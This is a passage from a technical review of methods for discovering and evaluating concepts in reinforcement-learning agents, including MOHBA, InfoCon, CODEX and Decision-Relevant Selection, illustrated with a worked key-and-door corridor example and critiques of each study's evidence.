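Even with perfect borders, we would still have to decide how many steps a concept needs. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) give the example of a robot that acts many times per second, for which "bend arm" makes sense only as a series of steps. Schut and colleagues call such concepts dynamic, and those that can be found in a single state static. For a self-driving car, being on the highway is static, while overtaking would be dynamic.

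VTCD can find concepts that span several video frames because the network receives the whole clip at once. Many agents receive only one state at a time, so a single activation may not cover a whole manoeuvre.

A concept can also depend on what the agent will do next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a board that the agent will solve within five moves in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A skilled agent may solve a board within five moves when a weak one would not, so nobody could label boards with this concept without knowing which agent will play them.

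### A corridor with a key and a door

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered from left to right. The key is in cell 1, the door is in cell 5, and the agent starts in cell 3. The agent picks up the key by entering cell 1. Entering cell 5 with the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The picture shows where the agent is but not whether it holds the key.

The value of a move is the return the agent can expect if it makes that move and then follows its policy. Researchers call this the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect play after the first move, the Q-values in the middle cell are:

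| State | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| With the key | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The agent should go left if it lacks the key and right if it has it. Without the key, an agent that goes left reaches the door on its sixth move, for a discounted return of $0.9^5\approx0.59$. But the picture is the same in both cases, so any method that clusters pictures will merge two states that a useful concept must separate.

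Clustering activations doesn't help if the network receives only the current picture, because the activations are then the same in both states. Such an agent would also play badly, since from the middle it couldn't tell whether to go left for the key or right for the door. An agent that solves the task reliably needs some kind of memory. Its activations may then differ between the two states, but k-means could still merge them if the agent's position affects the activations much more than having the key does.

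This problem is known as perceptual aliasing. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) cites work on it from 1992 and a 1994 attempt to solve it with memory. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) points out that a memory covering a fixed number of recent steps works only if the relevant event happened within those steps. In this corridor, the agent gets back to the middle two moves after picking up the key. In a corridor of 101 cells, getting back would take 50 moves, and a piece of the trajectory would have to be at least that long to show why the agent now goes right.

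Aliasing also affects realistic tasks. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests robots on scenes that look alike but require different actions, depending, for instance, on how many times the robot has already repeated a movement.

A researcher studying a classifier can add more photographs, but recording more runs of the same agent may not help, because the agent's policy determines which states appear in the data. A well-trained agent in the corridor always visits cells 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It moves right exactly when it holds the key, so a researcher can't tell from the recordings whether a cluster represents "holding the key" or "moving right". To separate the two, the researcher would have to put the agent in states it normally avoids, where it may behave unusually.

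### Importance over the long run

TCAV and Sobol indices measure how a concept affects one output, such as a class score, but there is more than one thing to explain about an agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things: the agent's behaviour (the actions it chooses), its outcomes (such as its return) and predictions of those outcomes. The paper shows that earlier methods based on Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP also uses, do not explain outcomes.

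In the corridor, the key seems much less important if we hide it from a predictor of the agent's return than if we hide it from the agent. When the agent is in the middle with the key, a perfect predictor gives 0.90. If we hide the key from the predictor, its best guess is about 0.75, the average of 0.90 and 0.59, because the agent passes through the middle once with the key and once without it. The key therefore seems to be worth about 0.15. But if we hide the key from the agent, and it then always goes left from the middle, its return falls from 0.90 to 0.

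*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, points out that this gap arises because scores computed from the predictor assume that the agent will still observe everything when it acts. To explain the outcome, a method must estimate the return of an agent whose policy has access to only some of the information, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. This is harder than testing a classifier because hiding information from an agent can change its next action and every later state.

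### Binary inputs and search

An agent's inputs may also differ from the pixels that most concept methods were designed for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the chess program's input as a stack of 8-by-8 grids. For each position, twelve grids use zeros and ones to mark where each kind of piece stands. Others show whose turn it is and which players may still castle, and two contain scaled move counters.

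Schut and colleagues note that saliency maps are generally unsuitable for binary inputs. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a chess square either holds a knight or doesn't. Covering part of the input is also a problem. An empty square is part of the position, so removing a knight creates a different position instead of hiding part of the original one. Methods that change activations avoid both problems, but the altered activations may not correspond to any legal position.

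AlphaZero also chooses its moves partly by searching possible continuations, and this search happens outside the network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex and found that the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. Until then, a method that examined only the network would miss concepts that the whole program already uses.

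### Requirements for an agent's concepts

Das and colleagues propose three requirements for a concept that explains why an agent takes an action in a given state:

- It should come from human knowledge of the task. "Capturing a queen" qualifies, but "higher Q-value" does not.
- It should relate to the agent's goal. "King safety" does, while "knight in A4" does not by itself.
- It should apply to many combinations of states and actions. "Checkmate" does, but a description of the whole board does not.

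They allow a concept to describe a series of steps where single steps mean too little, but they leave out actions that matter only because of what they make possible later, such as a pawn move that prepares the capture of a rook two moves later. The agent's first step towards the key is arguably such an action, so the definition doesn't cover one of the hardest cases. The first requirement would also exclude new chess ideas.

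In the method that Das and colleagues built, experts supply the concepts instead of an algorithm discovering them, and a network learns to match states and actions with written explanations. The researchers tested these explanations on people learning two games. In Connect 4, where players take turns dropping tokens into a grid, explaining individual moves improved people's scores. In Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines many times during a landing, explaining every step was much less useful. People improved significantly more when the researchers left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated explanations, for example by telling them to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. The right length for a piece therefore also depends on what people can follow.

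### Comparing plans in the user's own terms

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets the user propose an alternative to the agent's whole plan, then explains why that alternative would fail or cost more. The user also supplies the concepts, and a classifier learns to detect each one.

One example comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent jumps over a skull, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The method looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must be present for the action to work:

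1. It lists the concepts that are absent in the state where walking left fails, such as "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left".
2. It samples other states from similar situations and keeps those in which walking left works.
3. It rejects any concept that is absent in one of these states. The agent can walk left without being on a ladder, so "on a ladder" goes.

The explanation is a concept that has not been ruled out, in this case "no skull on the left". Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full version assigns each concept a probability instead of rejecting it after one counterexample. A similar search finds costs, such as a minimum cost of 500 for attacking when there is a skull on the left.

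If no concept survives, the user's list lacks the one that matters. This is an advantage over TCAV, where low scores don't indicate that a concept is missing. When one is missing, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using automatic discovery. For problems like the corridor, they propose detecting concepts from the history of states and actions, which would make "has picked up the key" a possible concept.

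The method found the right explanation in every test, on Montezuma's Revenge and variants of Sokoban. In one variant, players had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. The 23 people who received concept explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who received saliency maps. The maps highlighted the switch, but the concept explanations described the missing condition in words, which probably explains why people who received them were faster.

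### Decision-Relevant Selection

Neither of these methods measures whether a set of concepts is enough for good decisions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). A concept is decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions. DRS chooses up to $k$ concepts from a given list, and a new policy then learns to act using only those concepts.

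Their criterion comes from the theory of state abstraction, which studies when an agent can treat different states as the same. They measure the difference between two states by the largest gap between their Q-values for any action:

$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a\,|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$$

For the two states in the middle of the corridor, the gap is 0.14 for moving left and 0.42 for moving right, so $D=0.42$. If $g(s)$ lists which of the selected concepts are present in state $s$, the abstraction error is the largest difference between any two states that the concepts fail to separate:

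$$\epsilon(g)=\max_{s,s':\,g(s)=g(s')}D_{s,s'}$$

A known theorem then limits how much return the agent can lose by relying on the concepts. If $V^*(s)$ is the best possible expected return from state $s$, and $V_g(s)$ is the return of the best policy that uses only the selected concepts, then

$$V^*(s)-V_g(s)\le\frac{2\epsilon(g)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound is very loose. If no selected concept separates the two middle states, the error $\epsilon$ is at least 0.42, and the bound allows a loss of 84 in a task where the return can't exceed 1. The bound rules out nothing unless the error is below 0.005. The bound gives a reason to prefer a smaller error, but not a useful estimate of the loss.

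To choose the concepts, DRS solves an optimisation problem. Let $x_j$ be 1 if it selects concept $c_j$, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if it counts states $s$ and $s'$ as separated:

$$\min_{x,Y}\sum_{s,s'}D_{s,s'}(1-Y_{s,s'})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j x_j\le k,\qquad Y_{s,s'}\le\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf 1[c_j(s)\ne c_j(s')]$$

The second constraint allows $Y_{s,s'}$ to be 1 only if at least one selected concept differs between the two states. Another constraint requires the selected concepts to distinguish at least a fraction $\rho$ of the state pairs for which the policy chooses different actions.

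DRS needs estimates of the Q-values and an already trained policy, which it runs to collect states. For the video game Pong, the 228 concepts on the list could in theory form $2^{228}$ combinations, but only 1,951 appeared in 200,000 steps, because many combinations are physically impossible and the policy avoids others. The small number of combinations keeps the problem manageable, and the algorithm took less than ten minutes in every environment.

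Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error if $\rho=0$ and an extra constraint makes it separate pairs in order of their difference. But in their experiments they set $\rho$ to 0.75 and dropped the constraint because this worked better. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version they tested, which minimises a total over all pairs and may leave one very different pair merged.

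They compared DRS with random selection and two simple rules, each time selecting a quarter of the available concepts. When the agent received the correct value of every concept, the reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared as follows with that of the best alternative:

| Environment | Result with DRS |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 159% higher |
| Simulated insulin dosing | 44% higher |
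| MiniGrid (a grid with a key and a door) | 28% higher |
| Boxing (a video game) | 5% higher |
| Pong | Poor |

When a network predicted the concepts from images, sometimes wrongly, DRS and a variant that allows for such mistakes did best or nearly best in all four environments tested, including Pong. On a collection of bird photographs, DRS chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that people had selected by hand. This is weak evidence for the criterion, because simply picking the concepts that vary most gave the same 112.

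DRS selects concepts from a list that people or a language model must supply, rather than discovering them. If no concept on the list distinguishes two states, DRS can't create one that does. In the experiments with agents, the list consisted of thresholds on features that people had chosen, such as the speed of the ball in Pong. None of the 44 concepts for MiniGrid directly recorded whether the agent was holding the key, although the key's recorded position may reveal it.

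The criterion could still help check concepts from another method. A cluster that contains states with very different Q-values merges situations that the agent should treat differently. In the corridor, this check would reject the cluster for the middle cell, but only if the Q-values came from a model that accounted for whether the agent had the key.

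## What can be learned by clustering whole trajectories?

Treating each trajectory as a single piece avoids having to decide where to divide it. Omidshafiei and colleagues do this with the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), which groups recordings of several agents acting together. It needs only the states and actions, not the rewards or the agents' networks.

Return alone is a poor guide to what a group of agents has learned. In one test, three agents start at the centre of a plane, and each earns rewards by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar returns, but two of the three agents behaved differently from one run to the other.

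### One vector for the group and one for each agent

MOHBA is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the input from it. It gives trajectory $\tau$ a joint vector $z$, which describes what the agents do together, and a vector $z^i$ for each agent $i$. Each vector has four or eight numbers. An imitation policy $\pi^i$ receives the current state and $z^i$ and predicts the agent's action. Training maximises

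$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z^i)\Big]-\beta\Big(\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^i\mid\tau)\,\Vert\,p(z^i\mid z)\big)\Big]+\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of vectors that the encoder produces for a trajectory, $p$ is a learned distribution to which $q$ should stay close, and $\beta$ is a weight.

- The reconstruction term, with $\log\pi^i$, is high when the imitation policy gives a high probability to the action the agent really took. An agent at the centre of the plane could head for any hill, so $z^i$ has to record which one it chose.
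- The agent term penalises an agent's vector for differing from what the joint vector predicts. The joint vector therefore has to summarise the individual behaviours.
- The joint term keeps the joint vectors close to a mixture of eight bell curves, which encourages them to form clusters.

The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds to each action. MOHBA leaves out this factor because the choice of vectors doesn't affect it.

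### What the clusters showed

Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the hill-climbing agents 50 times and saved a trajectory every 200 steps, which gave 25,000 trajectories. One cluster of joint vectors contained trajectories from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. In another cluster, all three agents went to the top-left hill.

The two levels are more informative when the agents depend on each other. In one two-agent game, both agents earn a reward if they both go to region A, or if one goes to A and the other to B. Each agent learned to visit both regions, which allows four combinations, but MOHBA found only the three that earn a reward. In one training run, the pair kept switching between two joint behaviours, and the individual vectors showed that only one agent was changing its preference.

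The researchers compared MOHBA with two simpler methods. One was an LSTM, a network with memory, which learned to predict each next action. The other was a plain variational autoencoder with a joint vector but no vectors for individual agents. Cluster spread is the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster. For the hill-climbing data, the results were as follows, with lower numbers being better:

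| Method | Action-prediction loss | Cluster spread |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 |
| Plain variational autoencoder | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 |

MOHBA predicted actions far better than the plain autoencoder, but its clusters were no tighter when there were 16 of them, and very slightly looser when there were four or eight. Its better predictions may be partly due to its larger representation, because it has a vector for each agent while the plain version describes all three agents with one. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that longer vectors lowered MOHBA's loss. The plain version also found the same three clusters as MOHBA in the two-agent game. The main benefit of the hierarchy is that a user can trace a group's behaviour to individual agents. For example, when four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant, one cluster contained runs in which one leg had learned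 to walk while the other three stayed still.

A harder test used hide-and-seek, a game in which two hiders can move boxes and ramps to keep out two seekers. OpenAI had released networks from several stages of training, with human descriptions of what the agents did at each stage. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories from each of four stages and mixed them. MOHBA's clusters corresponded well to the four descriptions, which were "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". However, the researchers judged the match from plots and gave no score. Each description also applies to a whole stage, so the clusters could partly reflect other differences between the networks, such as how fast the agents move.

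### Adapting ConceptSHAP

MOHBA's clusters don't come with a measure of importance, so Omidshafiei and colleagues adapt ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' method for dividing completeness among concepts. They apply k-means to the joint vectors and use the cluster centres as concept vectors. They then score each trajectory's similarity to each concept, and a small network predicts some property of the trajectory from these scores alone. The completeness of the set of concepts is the network's accuracy on new trajectories.

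The hill-climbing trajectories were divided into five equal-sized classes by dispersion, which measures how far apart the agents end up, and separately by total return. The network predicted the dispersion class with 54% accuracy and the return class with 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The concepts therefore retain a good deal of information about both properties but also lose a lot.

ConceptSHAP then identified the most important concept for each class. In the 20 trajectories nearest to the concept for the lowest dispersion class, the agents hardly moved. In the next class they all went to the same hill, in the middle class they split between two hills, and in the top two classes they covered all three. The concepts for return were less clear. The average return was 671 for the second-lowest class and 611 for the middle one, so those two were in the wrong order.

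Yeh and colleagues originally used completeness to measure how much of a network's accuracy the concepts recover. MOHBA uses it to measure how well the concepts predict something the researchers calculated from the trajectory, so a high score doesn't establish that any agent uses those concepts.

### Behaviour without the computation behind it

MOHBA does not use the agents' networks, so it can analyse any agent, including a person, but it describes only behaviour, not the computation that produces it. In the corridor with the key and the door, one agent might keep track of whether it holds the key, while another might have memorised two moves left and four moves right. Their trajectories from the middle cell are identical, so MOHBA would describe both agents in the same way. But if both started in cell 4, the agent that had memorised its moves would turn back one cell short of the key.

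A single description can also obscure the difference between behaviours within one trajectory, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. Several methods therefore cut trajectories into segments.

### Borders from a graph of codes

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, let the borders emerge from clustering:

1. A transformer encodes each step together with the steps before it, and replaces the result with the nearest of 16 or 128 learned code vectors. It learns the codes by predicting later states from them.
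2. The codes become the nodes of a graph. The link between two codes should be strong if one often follows the other or if their vectors are similar.
3. Spectral clustering divides the graph into groups with weak links between them. Each group is a behaviour.

A new segment starts wherever two successive steps have codes from different groups. The graph is necessary because small variations can give the same behaviour several codes, so cutting at every change of code would produce too many segments. However, the published formula for a link adds the squared distance between the two vectors, which would strengthen links between dissimilar codes. This is the opposite of the intended effect, so it may be a misprint.

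The researchers applied the method to recordings of partly trained agents and found 10 behaviours in a simulated running cheetah, 12 in a grid with lava and two goals, and 10 in the submarine game Seaquest. Some are easy to recognise, such as "crossing lava" and "filling oxygen", but others are vague, such as the three Seaquest behaviours labelled "exploration variety". The researchers admit that some clusters are hard to verify by eye.

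They then train one policy on all the recordings and a separate imitator on the segments of each behaviour, and attribute each of the policy's actions to the behaviour whose imitator predicts it best. They report high accuracy but support this only with examples. A close match also doesn't show that the policy learned the action from those segments, since two behaviours may involve the same action in the same state. Removing the segments and retraining the policy would be a better test.

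### Borders at key states

*InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) discovers concepts in recordings of robot arms. The method learns a set of concept vectors and assigns each step to the most similar one, based on the current state and the history. A segment ends when the assigned concept changes, and its last state is a "key state", such as the moment when the gripper has grasped a cube.

Training shapes the concepts through two networks. The first predicts the key state that ends a segment from the current state and the concept. The second scores a state's compatibility with the concept from 0 to 1, to tell whether the state belongs to the concept's segments. The gradient of this score must also help predict the robot's next action, because a sensible action should make the state more compatible with the concept.

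Liu and colleagues tested the key states by using them to guide the training of new policies. They compared them with key states that people had defined and with those from AWE, a method that places them so that straight-line motion approximates the movement between them. The policies succeeded in the following shares of situations they had not met in training:

| Task | InfoCon | Human key states | AWE |
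|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube | 81% | 70% | 78% |
| Stack two cubes | 47% | 46% | 18% |
| Turn a tap of a familiar type | 52% | 57% | 50% |
| Turn a tap of a new type | 18% | 31% | 15% |
| Insert a peg | 18% | 17% | 4% |

InfoCon's key states were about as useful as the human ones, except on new types of tap. Success at moving a cube fell from 81% to 61% when the training left out the compatibility scores, and to 62% when it left out the prediction of key states.

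Concepts can be useful for training without making sense to people, so Liu and colleagues measured the gap between each human key state and the next discovered one. AWE's key states were closer than InfoCon's on three of the four tasks, although AWE's policies did worse. They conclude that the most effective concepts may not be the ones people would choose. The measure can't support much of a conclusion, because a method that marked every step as a key state would get a perfect score.

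### Sentences and world-model states

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) translates a trajectory into words before clustering. Fixed templates turn each step into sentences such as "The door is open", and a language model converts each sentence into a vector. HDBSCAN then clusters the vectors by finding dense groups and setting isolated points aside as noise. *CODEX* summarizes the trajectory with representative sentences from each cluster, in their original order. This reduced 145 sentences to 11 in a grid world with a key and a door, and 530 to 15 in the strategy game StarCraft II.

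Every sentence in the summary is accurate if the templates are, but the method can't discover a pattern that no template describes. It also doesn't divide the trajectory into segments. In StarCraft II, the same event could fall into different clusters early and late in a game, but only because the researchers had included step numbers in the sentences.

Mathes and colleagues also clustered the internal states of the agent's world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In one 24-step episode, the states formed three clusters, with transitions where the agent picked up the key and where the door opened. These are sensible places to divide the episode, but they may not reveal much about the agent's reasoning, since both events also change the picture that the world model has to represent. The approach failed in StarCraft II, where HDBSCAN marked every state in every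 episode as noise. The researchers suggest that the more complex game and shorter training may be the cause.

### A switch inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that a network represents extended behaviours. They trained a sequence model to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. Although the training data contained no goals or rewards, a linear classifier in the grid world could identify an agent's current subgoal from the model's activations, and it became more accurate as the agent progressed.

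To find the subgoals without labels, the researchers froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller. At each step it proposes a new code $\tilde c_t$ and mixes it with the previous one:

$$c_t=b_t\,\tilde c_t+(1-b_t)\,c_{t-1}$$

The switch $b_t$ takes values between 0, which keeps the old code, and 1, which replaces it with the new one. The code determines a matrix $U_t$, which changes the model's activation from $e_t$ to $e_t+U_te_t$. The metacontroller learns to make changes that improve the prediction of actions, while a penalty limits how much information the codes carry. During this training it has access to the whole recording, including later steps.

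The switch stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent started a new subgoal. These jumps matched the true boundaries between subgoals almost perfectly. When the sequence model and the metacontroller were trained together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start. This suggests that the frozen model had already formed a representation of the subgoals, which the metacontroller could then use.

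The codes also control behaviour. The researchers trained a policy to choose codes instead of individual actions, on tasks that had more subgoals than the recordings, in new orders. It learned to solve them with a high success rate. Ordinary training, which varied single actions, failed because the model completed such a task by chance only about once in a million attempts.

The metacontroller finds interventions that last for many steps, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs one activation at a time. But Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks from distinct subgoals, and the borders between interventions matched those between subgoals only when the penalty's weight was within a certain range. Nobody yet knows whether the method would find equally clean borders in a large language model.

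### Shared states for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text, for example to look up a customer's order and then issue a refund. Two attempts at the same task rarely use the same words, even when they take the same steps. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) pairs each action with the response it received and uses a separate text model to turn the pair into a vector. It then clusters the pairs from up to 50 attempts with HDBSCAN. Each cluster is a shared state, and an attempt becomes a path through these states.

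They tested whether the paths predict which attempts succeed, using three language models on customer service, software functions and medical diagnosis. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on about 33 attempts with known outcomes. Its score is the probability that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the classifier received only the states each attempt visited, without their order, its average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 across the nine combinations of model and subject.

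Adding sequences of up to five states lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, perhaps because 33 examples are too few to learn from sequences. The order of states may also be unnecessary for many tasks. In the corridor, for instance, a run that never visits cell 1 can't succeed.

A classifier that used the average of all the vectors in an attempt predicted success better than clustering did in six of the nine combinations. However, a person can follow the shared states and see where successful and failed attempts diverge. A state linked to failure doesn't necessarily cause it. For example, an apology to the customer may follow an earlier mistake. Gill and colleagues find the states separately for each task, so a state from one task has no counterpart in another. Like MOHBA, their method works without access to the agent's activations.

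### What counts as a unit?

These methods group very different things:

| Method | Unit | Where the unit ends |
|---|---|---|
| MOHBA | A whole trajectory | At the end of the run |
| Rishav and colleagues | Successive steps with related codes | Where the codes move to another group |
| InfoCon | The steps leading to a key state | Where the assigned concept changes |
| CODEX | A sentence about a fact or event | Set by the template |
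| Kobayashi and colleagues | The steps governed by one code | Where the learned switch fires |
| Gill and colleagues | An action and the response to it | After each response |

A long unit can capture a strategy but may combine several behaviours. A short one recurs more often, making runs easier to compare, but may leave out the earlier event that explains an action. The units also depend on settings the user must choose. With MOHBA, longer vectors tended to produce more clusters for the simulated cheetah. Rishav and colleagues adjusted the weight of distance in their graph until the clusters made sense to people. When CODEX required at least 20 sentences per cluster for one StarCraft II game, it discarded sentences about game units forming and leaving groups as noise. When the minimum was 10, it gave those sentences their own cluster.

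## What can be learned by clustering an agent's states one step at a time?

The shortest piece of a trajectory is a single step. Researchers can record the agent's activations at every step and group them the way ACE groups image segments, without having to find where one behaviour ends and the next begins. But a single step may not show why the agent acts, as in the corridor with the key and the door.

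### Early maps of Atari and chess agents

Deep Q-networks play video games by estimating the Q-value of every possible action from the last few frames. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the activations of the 512-unit last hidden layer of such networks in 120,000 game states. They used the t-SNE algorithm to place the states on a flat map, with similar activations close together. They then coloured the map by quantities such as the oxygen level or the number of bricks left, to see what neighbouring states had in common.

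They also grouped the states automatically. Each state $x_t$ became three numbers, its two map coordinates and the network's estimate of its value. A modified k-means then assigned step $t$ to the cluster whose centre $\mu_i$ minimises

$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w}\lVert x_j-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

The sum includes the $w$ steps before and after, so a state that briefly resembles another cluster stays grouped with the states around it in time. The 15 to 25 clusters became the states of a simplified decision process, and each transition from one cluster to another became a skill. The researchers used the recordings to estimate how long each skill takes, how much reward it brings and how often the agent uses it.

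In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent stayed in three clusters until it had dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall. It then moved to other clusters and tried to keep the ball above the bricks. Another cluster held states in which a bug had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel, so it was probably responding to what the ball could do next as well as to the picture.

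In Seaquest, the clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. But picking up a diver didn't raise the network's value estimate, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. The network could therefore represent a fact about the game without having learned how that fact affects future reward.

Zahavy and colleagues compared their chosen clusters with 10,000 random groupings, none of which scored better. This is a weak test, because the scores reward compact clusters in which the agent stays for a long time, and successive game frames are already similar. They inspected the clusters without altering any activations. A companion paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), built such models automatically for two Atari games but described itself as work in progress that still lacked quantitative results.

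*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applied NMF to the activations of each layer of the chess network to find patterns that don't depend on existing human concepts. Some of the factors were related to the network's choice of move. The paper calls this a proof of concept. A factor that varies with the chosen move may not influence it, and testing for influence would require changing the factor and seeing whether the move changes.

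### The phases of a running cheetah

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for the phases of a stride in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a front leg and a back leg. They recorded 5,000 states of a trained agent, each consisting of 17 measurements of the body, such as its height and the angles and speeds of its joints. They did not use the network's activations.

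They reduced the states to two dimensions and clustered them with every number of clusters $K$ from 2 to 20. They kept the number that made the next cluster easiest to predict, which they measured by the conditional entropy

$$H(K)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of states in cluster $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of those states that are followed by a state in cluster $j$. This produced ten clusters, numbered 0 to 9, which correspond to recognisable moments such as the front leg landing or the body leaning back. Most have one usual successor. For example, cluster 2 followed cluster 1 in 98% of cases. The exception is cluster 5, the moment of take-off, after which the cheetah went straight to the start of its next stride in 51% of cases and first made a second landing and jump in 45%.

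To explain the fork, Yasui and colleagues modelled the policy's actions in each phase as a sum of separate effects, one for each measurement. The models explained 61% to 90% of the variation in the actions. At take-off, the body's rotation speed had a stronger effect on the actions before the longer route than before the shorter one. The researchers conclude that the policy switches between the two routes depending on this rotation.

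The body's physics could also produce the fork. A cheetah that rotates too fast may land on its back leg whatever the policy does. Changing the rotation speed at take-off in the simulator would show whether that speed causes the longer route, and holding the policy's actions fixed would help separate the policy's contribution from the body's. Yasui and colleagues ran neither test. They also write that the policy has acquired the phases internally, but their method, like MOHBA, describes only behaviour.

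### Agents trained to form concepts

Researchers can also build the clustering into the agent, which changes its training. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, did this partly because t-SNE is unstable. It arranged the same activations differently when they changed the random seed or used half as many states.

They replaced t-SNE with a small network that learns alongside the agent and gives each activation two coordinates. If $p_{ij}$ is the similarity of states $i$ and $j$ in activation space, and $q_{ij}$ is their similarity on the map, the network minimises

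$$-\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

This measure is lowest when the two sets of similarities agree. Eight cluster centres on the map move towards nearby states, and the index of the nearest centre becomes an extra input to the policy. The agents scored about as well as ordinary ones on four games that generate new levels automatically. New levels matter because, in a game with fixed scenery, states may have similar activations only because their pixels are similar.

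In Ninja, where the player jumps between ledges, one cluster covered walking along a ledge before a jump to a higher one, and another covered the final approach to the goal. Fifteen people each watched clips from the clusters of two games. They rated statements such as "the clips in this cluster show the same skill", and the average ratings for three games ranged from 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5. These ratings are hard to interpret without ratings of random clusters to compare them with, especially since the researchers gave the participants a description of each skill.

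A comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Training reduced how often the cluster changed between consecutive steps from 28% to 11% in FruitBot and from 58% to 22% in Jumper, but left it at 27% in Ninja. In all three games, the states within a cluster differed more in their pixels after training. Random groups would also contain very different pictures, so this pixel result supports the researchers' interpretation only when combined with the clips.

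Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents naturally group states by meaning. However, their t-SNE map of an ordinary agent showed no clear clusters, and they acknowledge that the extra training terms pull the states of a cluster closer together. The experiment shows that an agent can form such clusters without playing worse, but it is weaker evidence that agents form them without the extra terms.

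The researchers ran one small intervention, in Jumper, where the agent looks for a carrot with the help of an on-screen radar. They suspected that one cluster depended on the radar alone, so they erased the carrot from a picture, and the state stayed in the same cluster. This supports their suspicion about what places a state in the cluster, though only for one picture. They could also have tested how the cluster affects behaviour by giving the policy a different cluster number, but they report no such test.

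Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did force their concepts on and off. They trained teams of agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, where each agent sees only its surroundings. A network with memory summarises what an agent has seen and done, and 16 "slots" turn the summary into concepts. Each slot $k$ estimates the probability $p_k$ that its concept is present, and uses it to mix two vectors:

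$$c_k=p_k\,c_k^{+}+(1-p_k)\,c_k^{-}$$

The agent computes its Q-values from a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depend on a summary of the whole team's concepts. Nobody labels the slots, but training requires the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent observes.

Sun and colleagues named the slots by measuring how strongly each one affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, and then matching every part to a single slot. They then held each of the 11 named slots at $p_k=0$ or $p_k=1$ for ten battles of three units against five. The unmodified team won every battle.

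| Name of the slot | Win rate, forced off | Win rate, forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Last action | 60% | 90% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Unit type | 80% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Each setting was tested in only ten battles, so a win rate of 90% reflects a single defeat, and the small drops mean little. The large drops clearly show that the agents depend on some of the slots. Both settings for enemy 1 lowered the win rate, so that slot seems to matter because its value changes during the battle.

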